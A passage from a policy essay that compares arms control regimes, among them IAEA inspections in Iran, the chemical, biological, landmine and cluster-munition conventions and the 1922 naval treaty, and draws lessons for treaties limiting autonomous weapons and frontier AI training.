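A new enrichment plant at Isfahan shows the conflict between the two methods. Iran told the agency about the plant just before the war, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

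The two sides disagree about who is to blame for the lost access. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency says blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, and it fears that the agency's information will reach its attackers. This is a sharp case of the trade-off between transparency and security, because an inspector who confirms where the uranium is also gives an attacker the location to strike.

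The Western governments answer that Iran is stonewalling. They accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but their joint statement to the board, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), argues that Iran can host inspectors whenever it sees an interest in doing so. Inspectors did visit the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in June and September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Grossi has also dismissed the safety argument, pointing out that his staff have kept working in wartime Ukraine.

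Both have a point. Inspections were already declining before the bombing, because Iran had been restricting inspectors since 2021. But until June 2025 inspectors were still visiting the declared enrichment plants and measuring what they produced, and that ended within days of the bombing. Iran has chosen to keep inspectors out since then, under continuing threat from the attackers.

Whether the bombing counts as enforcement depends on which rule is being enforced. If the rule is that Iran must not have a bomb, the strikes may have delayed a breach. But the board's June 2025 finding concerned Iran's lack of cooperation, and Iran now cooperates far less than it did before. The Security Council never authorised the attacks, and the agency's members had resolved years earlier that an armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. Iran may also leave the treaty. Parlamentskaya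 Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave.

In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and some historians think the attack pushed Saddam Hussein towards the secret programme that inspectors later missed. The bombing in 1991 also missed much of that programme. Inspectors found and dismantled it afterwards, backed by a Security Council order and with access that the defeated government had to grant. Force seems to have served the rule best where it led to inspectors gaining access, whereas in Iran it has so far led to them losing it.

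The comparison is discouraging for AI. A government could destroy the chips in a rival's data centre by bombing it, but a copy of the trained model might survive somewhere no inspector had seen.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, with no exception for great powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watches members destroy the stocks they declare and also inspects ordinary chemical plants. Eight countries declared stocks totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

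The United States finished destroying its chemical weapons 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, and Russia finished five years after it. The other members let both continue under supervision, because the delays were public and came mainly from the cost and difficulty of burning or neutralising poison safely. The Chayeses' theory explains this well. Threats would have added little, since both governments wanted to be rid of the weapons.

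Secret stocks and actual attacks were much harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The threat of force helped to get inspectors in, and Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals within roughly a year. Establishing blame for later attacks took much longer. OPCW investigators did not conclude until April 2020 that Syria's air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, and members suspended some of Syria's rights a year after that. Part of the delay arose because Russia had vetoed an extension of the earlier investigation, so members had to vote to create a new team.

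Russia's record shows the limits of checking declarations. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stock. Less than six months later, someone used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. OPCW laboratories identified the poison. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, but no inspectors searched for a hidden stock.

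In this situation, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no state has ever done so. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspection can start within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state cannot refuse it. The executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority.

States probably have several reasons for not using the procedure. The accuser would have to say what it suspects and where, which could expose its spies. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state could claim that they had cleared it. The accused state can also keep inspectors outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which gives it some time to hide evidence. It might also demand an inspection of the accuser in return. A state that cheats has little reason to fear a procedure that has gone unused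 for almost 30 years, though some officials would say that its mere existence deters cheating.

Short-notice visits worked better where nobody had to make an accusation. Under New START, each country used its quota of 18 inspections whether or not it suspected anything, so visits were routine and not insulting. The International Atomic Energy Agency's visits under the Additional Protocol are similar. If an AI agreement relied on challenge inspections alone, governments might never dare to request one. A delay of four and a half days would also leave ample time to delete the records of a training run.

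### Conditions shared by the cases that worked

The clearest successes are the destruction of the INF missiles, the destruction of declared chemical stocks, and the first decade of New START. In each case, the governments had largely decided that they could do without what they were giving up if others gave it up too, and inspectors protected a bargain that the governments wanted. Where a government wanted the weapon more than the bargain, as in North Korea, inspectors could expose the cheating but could not persuade the government to give up the weapon.

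The inspectors could also count physical weapons and materials. Missiles, warheads and chemical agents take time to produce in large quantities, and hiding small quantities gave a state little advantage. The other side therefore had time to detect a significant breach and respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency scheduled its inspections on the same principle. Large clusters of AI chips suit this approach fairly well because they are bulky and take a long time to build, but trained models do not, because they are easy to copy.

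In every successful case, someone besides the inspectors was also watching for violations. Inspectors under the INF Treaty and New START went only to declared sites, and each government used its own satellites and spies to look for undeclared ones. Iraq's programme went unnoticed because intelligence agencies missed it as well. An AI treaty between countries with strong intelligence services would have this advantage if those services can learn to recognise a hidden data centre from outside.

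The United States and Russia could each respond to a breach by rearming, which gave both a reason to comply as long as they valued the limits. But the threat of rearming offered no way to correct a single violation while keeping the treaty, and the INF Treaty ended because it lacked such a remedy.

Every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Baker notes that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more to their security. The nuclear agency began by inspecting research reactors and later covered all of a country's declared nuclear material. These steps took decades, and the largest came only after Iraq had almost built a bomb. Baker therefore recommends setting up a limited system for AI early, with powers that members can extend quickly once they are willing.

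## Treaties without inspectors: warships, germ weapons, landmines and cluster bombs

Baker's advice to start small assumes that governments will admit at least a few inspectors. The 1922 naval treaty, the ban on germ weapons and the bans on landmines and cluster bombs provide for no routine inspections. Their members have had to rely on what attachés and spies could see, on other governments' reports about themselves, and occasionally on defectors.

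### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning enormous new battleships. Japan spent about a third of its government budget on its navy in 1921, and the US Congress was tired of paying for the American fleet. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 large warships, some of them half built. Scharre and Lamberth identify avoiding a costly naval race as a primary motive for signing the treaty that resulted.

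The treaty of February 1922 kept most of Hughes's plan. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers and set a separate limit for aircraft carriers.

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
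| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a new battleship for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The negotiators defined a ship's tonnage as its weight when ready for sea but without fuel, which suited navies that had to cross oceans.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of American strength and accepted 60. American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for the lower figure if pressed. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, so neither could easily fight close to Japan.

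The treaty had no inspectors and no penalties. It hardly needed inspectors to catch an extra battleship, which took years to build and employed thousands of people in a port that foreign attachés could visit. Navies cheated on weight instead, and several built cruisers above the limit of 10,000 tons. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British dockyard discovered that it was much heavier than Italy had declared. Britain seems to have done nothing about it. Attachés had no way to weigh the ships they saw, which probably explains how the United States missed most of Japan's violations even though warships are easy to see.

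Downs and colleagues' example of a battleship 95 percent heavier than announced is almost certainly the *Yamato*. Japan began building it in November 1937, after the treaty had lapsed, so its secrecy about the ship did not breach the treaty. Japan hid the *Yamato* and its sister ship behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated their size well into the war, which shows the risk of relying too much on a weapon's visibility.

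Competition soon shifted to ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. The treaty capped the size of a cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so navies kept building them at the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this because Britain and the United States could not agree on how many cruisers each needed. The London treaty of 1930 capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. In Japan, many naval officers considered the London terms a humiliation. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted them, and over the next few years opponents of the treaties drove their supporters out of the navy's leadership.

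Japan then demanded equality with the United States and Britain, which refused. On 29 December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. One member's notice ended the treaty for all five, so no member would stay bound after a rival had left. The limits expired on 31 December 1936.

A government that wanted a much bigger fleet could not build one in secret, because warships are so visible, and the treaty did not penalize leaving, so leaving was the natural choice. Visibility also gave the other members time to respond. The United States began new battleships in 1937, and in July 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the fleet by about 70 percent, which Japan could not hope to match. But the United States, despite ample warning, moved slowly for much of that time, and few of the new ships were ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

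### Germ weapons and the Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, having concluded that a country with nuclear weapons had little use for it. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a flask of anthrax is lawful can therefore depend on whether it is meant for vaccines or weapons. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

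The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and was one of the three governments that kept its official documents. Yet it was greatly expanding its germ weapons programme at about the time the convention took effect. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

The first public sign came in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked for an explanation, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat, which some American scientists thought plausible. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the suspected leak. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

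Britain and the United States had learned the scale of the programme by then. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect. Both governments protested to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they did not want to weaken him. Their experts visited four Soviet sites in 1991 and met considerable obstruction. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The American government now accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

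Soviet officials seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but without inspectors the United States had no good way to prove it. The usual argument for inspectors is that they catch cheats. They can also protect an honest government from a rival's suspicion, but only if they can recognise compliance, which is hard with germ weapons.

### Who stopped the verification protocol

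Members negotiated an addition to the convention from 1995 to 2001. Under the draft, governments would have had to declare certain laboratories and factories to a new organisation, which would have visited some of them and investigated suspected breaches. Wan and colleagues write that major powers blocked it. The decisive objection came from the Bush administration, which rejected the whole draft in July 2001 and tried to end the negotiators' mandate that December. Other governments, including China, Iran and Russia, had objected to important parts of the text, but the American refusal meant they did not have to say whether they would accept the final version.

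Washington argued that the visits would not catch a cheat, because a weapons laboratory can look just like a lawful one. It also said they would expose its defences against germ attack and the trade secrets of its drug companies. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret germ defence projects, some of which came close to what the convention forbids. Inspectors might have asked about these projects, so the security argument may partly have reflected a wish to avoid scrutiny of them.

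The claim that inspection could not work was partly right. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than the protocol would have given anyone, yet they took until 1995 to make Iraq admit that it had produced germ weapons. They did eventually succeed, and one of their best clues came from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use.

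In September 2025, Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". AI could plausibly search millions of shipping records, scientific papers and satellite images for anomalies like the Iraqi imports, without anyone having to enter a laboratory. But it would still depend on records that governments can falsify or withhold. Once it flagged a suspicious plant, somebody would have to visit, and the disputes of 2001 would resume. Each government would also want to know who had built the system and what data it was trained on.

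In 2022 members created a working group whose subjects include verification, which they had not formally discussed since 2001. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres told this group in December 2026, more than a year after Trump's speech, that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance.

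### How Ottawa and Oslo avoided the veto

Landmines and cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area, are easier to recognise than a weapons laboratory, but the negotiating rules made them hard to ban. Governments discussed both weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members take decisions by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. In 1996 the members agreed only to restrict landmines.

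Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Governments that wanted a ban wrote the text with campaigners. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get it, and stayed out of the treaty. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed that December. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

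Norway used a similar method for cluster bombs in 2007. Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the Geneva talks: governments committed themselves to the goal before negotiations began, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups. Governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. The earlier success probably helped, and Lamberth and Scharre doubt that the cluster bomb ban would have been possible without it. The drafters also made a concession to American allies by letting them continue to fight alongside countries that use the weapon.

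China, Russia and the United States did not join the ban on landmines or the ban on cluster bombs. Denying these countries a veto meant proceeding without them, but it also let the drafters write a simple prohibition instead of a list of permitted uses. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances.

### What members and non-members did

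The bans on landmines and cluster bombs rely on annual reports by governments and monitoring by campaigners instead of inspectors. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty* (2026) reports that the treaty's 162 members have destroyed more than 53 million mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists 112 members and another 12 countries that have signed but not ratified. All 41 members that had stocks to destroy have declared them destroyed, a total of almost 1.5 million cluster bombs containing 179 million small explosives. Britain found stocks it had not known about, voluntarily reported them and destroyed them.

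The selection problem noted in the comparison of treaties applies to many members, which never had or wanted these weapons. It does not explain why others destroyed stocks their armies had paid for, although most of those armies did not expect to fight a land war at home. Human Rights Watch (2026) finds no confirmed case of a member using cluster bombs since governments adopted the convention. There is more evidence of members breaking the landmine ban. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine, a member, has laid new mines, apparently dropping some from drones. Thailand has presented evidence that newly laid mines injured its soldiers on the border with Cambodia, another member, which denies laying them.

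The United States, which belongs to neither treaty, is the best evidence that the treaties affect non-members. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) recounts that for decades the country made no new antipersonnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It was also the largest donor to mine clearance. Stigma may have contributed to this restraint, but so did the fact that the United States had little need for mines in the wars it was fighting. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that would let American commanders use them anywhere in the world.

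Other non-members show even less restraint. Myanmar and Russia use landmines extensively, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), a yearly survey by campaigners. Human Rights Watch reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster bombs between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Eighteen countries outside the convention on cluster bombs still produce them or reserve the right to. Handicap International (2026) reports that in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster bombs for the United States.

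Thailand regularly votes for the yearly UN resolution supporting the cluster bomb convention, but it fired cluster bombs into Cambodia in 2025. China also votes for the resolution and still makes the weapons. Such a vote commits a government to almost nothing, so large UN majorities for a resolution on AI weapons are weak evidence that the governments behind them will accept limits.

Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). That figure reflects wars fought largely by governments and armed groups outside the ban, so it is weak evidence of whether members comply. But it does show that members' compliance protects only some of the people campaigners wanted the treaty to protect.

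### Why Russia's neighbours left

Lithuania left the cluster bomb convention on 6 March 2025, becoming the first country to withdraw from a treaty of this type. Five of Russia's neighbours then left the landmine ban. The joining years below come from ICDS (2026), an Estonian research institute, and most of the departure dates come from MAG, a mine clearance charity.

| Country | Joined the landmine ban | Left |
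|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 |

They had joined when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, landmines became much more valuable to them because they slow infantry on a long land border. In *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs gives the country's defence needs as the reason for leaving. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply. Lehto (2025), in *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, reports that Finland and Lithuania planned to start making their own mines in 2026, and Poland has similar plans. The five countries were no longer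 willing to accept a limit that Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, had never accepted. They were not responding to a breach, because Russia never belonged to the treaty.

Because they feared invasion, the withdrawal clause gave them a good reason to leave while they were still at peace. A member can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to prevent armies from dropping the ban during a war. Ukraine had not left while it was at peace, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not permit.

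At their meeting in December 2025, the other members did no more than express regret over the withdrawals and affirm that no member may suspend its obligations. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this wording was too weak. It is hard to see what more the members could have done to Ukraine, since few governments wanted to punish a country fighting an invader whose own army was laying mines on a huge scale.

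The landmine ban is still slowly gaining members elsewhere. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, and Lebanon joined in 2026. Lebanon has a tense border, so other threatened countries will not necessarily leave. The five countries that left had each kept the ban for more than a decade, and they left openly, as Japan did in 1934.

### Submarines that had to surface

Some rules allow a weapon but restrict how it is used. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and ensure the crew's safety before it sank a merchant ship. Germany at first tried to comply. But a submarine on the surface is slow and thinly protected, and Lamberth and Scharre note that even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten it. Britain armed its merchant ships, which made the rule even more dangerous to follow.

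The response to Germany's breaches was as strong as any in the history of arms control. American protests after the sinking of the *Lusitania* in 1915 and another attack in 1916 persuaded Germany to limit its attacks for a time. In February 1917 it resumed sinking ships without warning because its admirals had promised that Britain would give in within five months. The German government knew this might bring the United States into the war but judged the risk worth taking. The United States entered the war in April, partly because of the sinkings, and helped to defeat Germany.

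Governments restated the same rule in 1930 and again in 1936, when Germany accepted it too. It failed again in the Second World War. The rule deprived submarine crews of their best protection, and every major navy that had a reason to break it did so. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to sink Japanese shipping without warning. When the Nuremberg tribunal tried the German admiral Karl Dönitz, it found that he had broken the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on those breaches, given what the British and American navies had done.

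### Gas, and restraint by fear of retaliation

Gas had a similar start. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915, Germany released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the Allied trenches, which was technically allowed because the declaration covered only projectiles. The Allies soon used gas too, and by the end of the war it had killed about 90,000 soldiers without giving either side victory. Lamberth and Scharre think restraint was so hard to achieve partly because nobody had known beforehand how useful gas would be.

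The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession. Britain, France and the Soviet Union reserved the right to retaliate with gas. In practice the protocol was a promise not to use gas first, and the major armies entered the Second World War with large stocks of it.

Germany and the Allies hardly used chemical weapons against one another in the Second World War. In 1942 Winston Churchill announced that if Germany used gas on the Soviet army, Britain would use it on German cities. Franklin Roosevelt made a similar threat the next year. Germany had the nerve agent tabun, which the Allies lacked, but it was restrained partly by its experts' mistaken belief that the Allies probably had nerve agents too.

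The exceptions are the best evidence that fear of retaliation was a large part of why states did not use gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could respond with gas. Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas on an enormous scale in its death camps, where the victims had no means of retaliation. Law and conscience did not rule out gas for the democracies either. In 1940 Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if German troops landed.

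Fear of retaliation was one reason for restraint, but many officers also disliked gas because it slowed their own troops and depended on the weather. If they had expected gas to bring a quick victory, the threat of retaliation might well have failed to prevent its use, just as the threat of American entry into the war failed to stop Germany's submarine attacks.

In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, gas had a modest T (the payoff from cheating while the other side complies) and a very short L (the time to detection), since soldiers know within minutes that they are under gas attack. The other side could also respond at once, because the protocol let everyone keep stocks. This explains why the protocol could work without inspectors. When governments decided to abolish their stocks in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, they gave up the ability to retaliate in kind and needed inspectors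 instead.

### Autonomous weapons

A ban on owning autonomous weapons would most likely follow the same course as the ban on landmines. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it without a further human decision. Willing governments could write a simple ban outside Geneva, and many countries would join, but the main producers would stay out. Members that later felt threatened by a non-member would have the same reason to leave that Finland and Poland had for leaving the landmine treaty. Drones already matter more in the war in Ukraine than antipersonnel mines do.

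Campaigners would also have less evidence with which to stigmatize violators. A deminer who digs up a mine knows that somebody broke the rule, and often who made the mine. The wreck of a drone seldom shows whether a person or a program chose its last target, so campaigners could report the deaths but might not be able to prove the violation.

A rule that a human must approve each attack looks more like the submarine rule. Operators approve targets over a radio link, which the enemy can jam. A jammed drone that waits for permission is useless, like a submarine that surfaces to give warning, while one that continues without approval can still hit its target. Both sides in a hard war would therefore feel pressure to drop the rule. It would hold best for weapons whose operators have time and a secure connection, but those are the weapons in which armies least need autonomy.

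Fear of retaliation could restrain the most visible uses, such as releasing swarms of armed drones over a city, because the victim would know what had happened and could do the same. Lamberth and Scharre also find that a weapon may be easier to ban before armies rely on it. Armies are quickly coming to rely on simple autonomous drones, if they do not already.

### Frontier models

A limit on large training runs has most in common with the Washington Naval Treaty, because only a few countries matter and the installations are huge, expensive and slow to build. Negotiators would again argue over ratios, and a country held to 60 percent of its rival's computing power might come to resent the limit, as Japan did. Companies would turn to whatever the treaty left unrestricted, such as better algorithms or many runs just under the ceiling, much as navies turned to cruisers. Outsiders could count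 data centres more easily than they could tell what was running inside them, just as they could count warships more easily than they could check their tonnage.

The naval comparison is too optimistic in one respect. When Japan gave notice in 1934, it had no spare battleships, so the other powers had years to react. A country that left an AI treaty could keep the chips it had gathered, much as North Korea kept its nuclear material. Two years' notice would therefore give little protection unless the treaty also took chips out of use or placed them under guard, much as the 1922 treaty required its members to scrap finished battleships.

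Rules about the purpose of AI research, or about what a company may teach a model, would be closer to the germ weapons convention. The same staff and machines can do both permitted and forbidden work, and the difference depends largely on intent. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out could reuse the American objections of 2001 almost word for word, because AI companies guard their methods at least as closely as drug companies do.

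Neither the landmine bans nor the gas protocol offers much help with frontier AI models. The United States and China would probably not join a ban patterned on the landmine bans. Fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas partly because a country gained so little by using it first, and a country may gain more from a forbidden training run.

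## What governments have agreed on military AI so far

Since 2013, governments have been deciding whether to accept proposed limits on military AI. Their choices are more direct evidence of how they would treat such limits than comparisons with warships and landmines.

### The Geneva convention and its consensus rule

The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum where governments failed to ban landmines in 1996. The 1980 convention consists mostly of procedural rules. Its prohibitions are in five protocols, on weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the members that accept it. The convention has 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, but it has no inspectors.

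Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes this as a de facto veto. Members last adopted a protocol in 2003. Russia objects to a protocol on autonomous weapons even though it could let the others write one and not join, presumably because a ban would make its weapons harder to defend in public, as the landmine ban may have done for American mines.

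The talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Members agreed in November 2013 to discuss the subject, and a formal group of experts began work in 2017. In 2019 members endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they told the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding.

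### The October 2026 vote

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all UN members debate disarmament, voted on a resolution about these talks. It called on the convention's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Løvold reports that 163 countries voted in favour and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

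The United States voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and first voted against one in 2025. The resolutions had become more demanding by then, but the change of government in the United States probably mattered more.

The 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty. An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so a government could vote for the resolution without wanting binding rules. During the review conference three weeks later, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist. Part of the gap may arise because many UN members do not belong to the convention.

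### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what the experts should do next, and had three proposals to choose from. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. The United States suggested five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

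The positions in the table come from Jurist and from Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico and the American broadcaster NPR.

| Government | Position at the conference |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding protocol |
| France | A "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
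| Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| United States | Voluntary norms |
| Russia | No formal negotiations, because existing law is enough |

Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had not voted against the resolution in New York. They seem to have had no objection to a call for negotiations until it became possible that the negotiations would produce a law.

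China is on neither the list of votes against nor the diplomats' list of countries that resisted. Its position has been ambiguous for years. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper defined unacceptable weapons by a set of features, which included being impossible to stop once started and extending their own abilities by learning. Armies are unlikely to want such weapons, so a ban based on this definition would restrict China very little. China can also leave the blocking to Russia and the United States as long as they are willing to do it.

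Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other countries talked informally. In the final hours Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. Delegates reached a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

Under the deal, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes the conference president, Julien Thöni, as saying that some countries objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The experts are supposed to work out which weapons the law of war already forbids and which states should regulate. Members will not decide whether the instrument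 is binding until the draft is finished.

The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, regretted the outcome. The new mandate goes slightly further than the 2023 one, since the experts may now draft a whole instrument instead of elements of one. The governments that oppose a treaty gave up almost nothing, because any of them can still block a binding protocol in 2028 or decline to join one that is adopted.

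### Should willing states negotiate elsewhere?

Governments that want a treaty could leave Geneva and write one by majority vote, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs.

The best reason to act now is that waiting may achieve nothing, since a single objection could block the result of two years of careful drafting. Delay will also make a ban harder to obtain as armies come to rely on the weapons. Some of the reluctant countries might join later. Britain and Japan belong to the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, and Turkey to the landmine ban, so resistance in Geneva does not always last.

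The argument against an AI weapons treaty is that the countries with the most advanced weapons would stay out. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI weapons treaty without the main military powers might have more influence, because many more countries can build armed drones than nuclear bombs, but it would not affect the most dangerous rivalries. The timing is also worse than it was for the landmine ban. Finland and Poland, which have just left that ban, would have little reason to accept a new limit that Russia rejects.

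Opponents of leaving also argue that Geneva is the only forum where the countries that want a ban and the countries that own the weapons discuss the same text. If the countries that want a ban left, the others might not agree even on guidelines. The American preference for voluntary norms has some merit, since an army may follow a guideline it helped write more readily than a treaty it rejects. But nobody has yet shown that the United States or Russia would accept a guideline that changed how their forces fight.

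The willing governments could help draft the text in Geneva and take it elsewhere if another government blocks it in 2028. Canada did much the same with landmines after 1996. Trying Geneva first would delay them by two years, but it seems the better choice unless the talks stall early. A treaty made this way would mostly bind countries that already want restraint, so it would provide little evidence of whether anyone could enforce rules on a great power.

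### What the United States and China have told each other

The two governments whose agreement matters most for AI have reached three understandings, none of which is a treaty. The record of what they agreed has become less detailed.

| Understanding | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima: humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official account of the meeting | Official account of the meeting |
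| September 2026, Washington: a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | Government announcement of the channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen: humans stay involved in major military decisions | Television interview with the Treasury secretary | General call for human control of AI, with no mention of military decisions |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the short, clear wording in their accounts of the meeting. Neither country was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles, so the promise required little change from them. It did not specify how much a human has to do in making that decision.

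The second understanding began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where the two governments agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Economic officials led the preparations. On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes these talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

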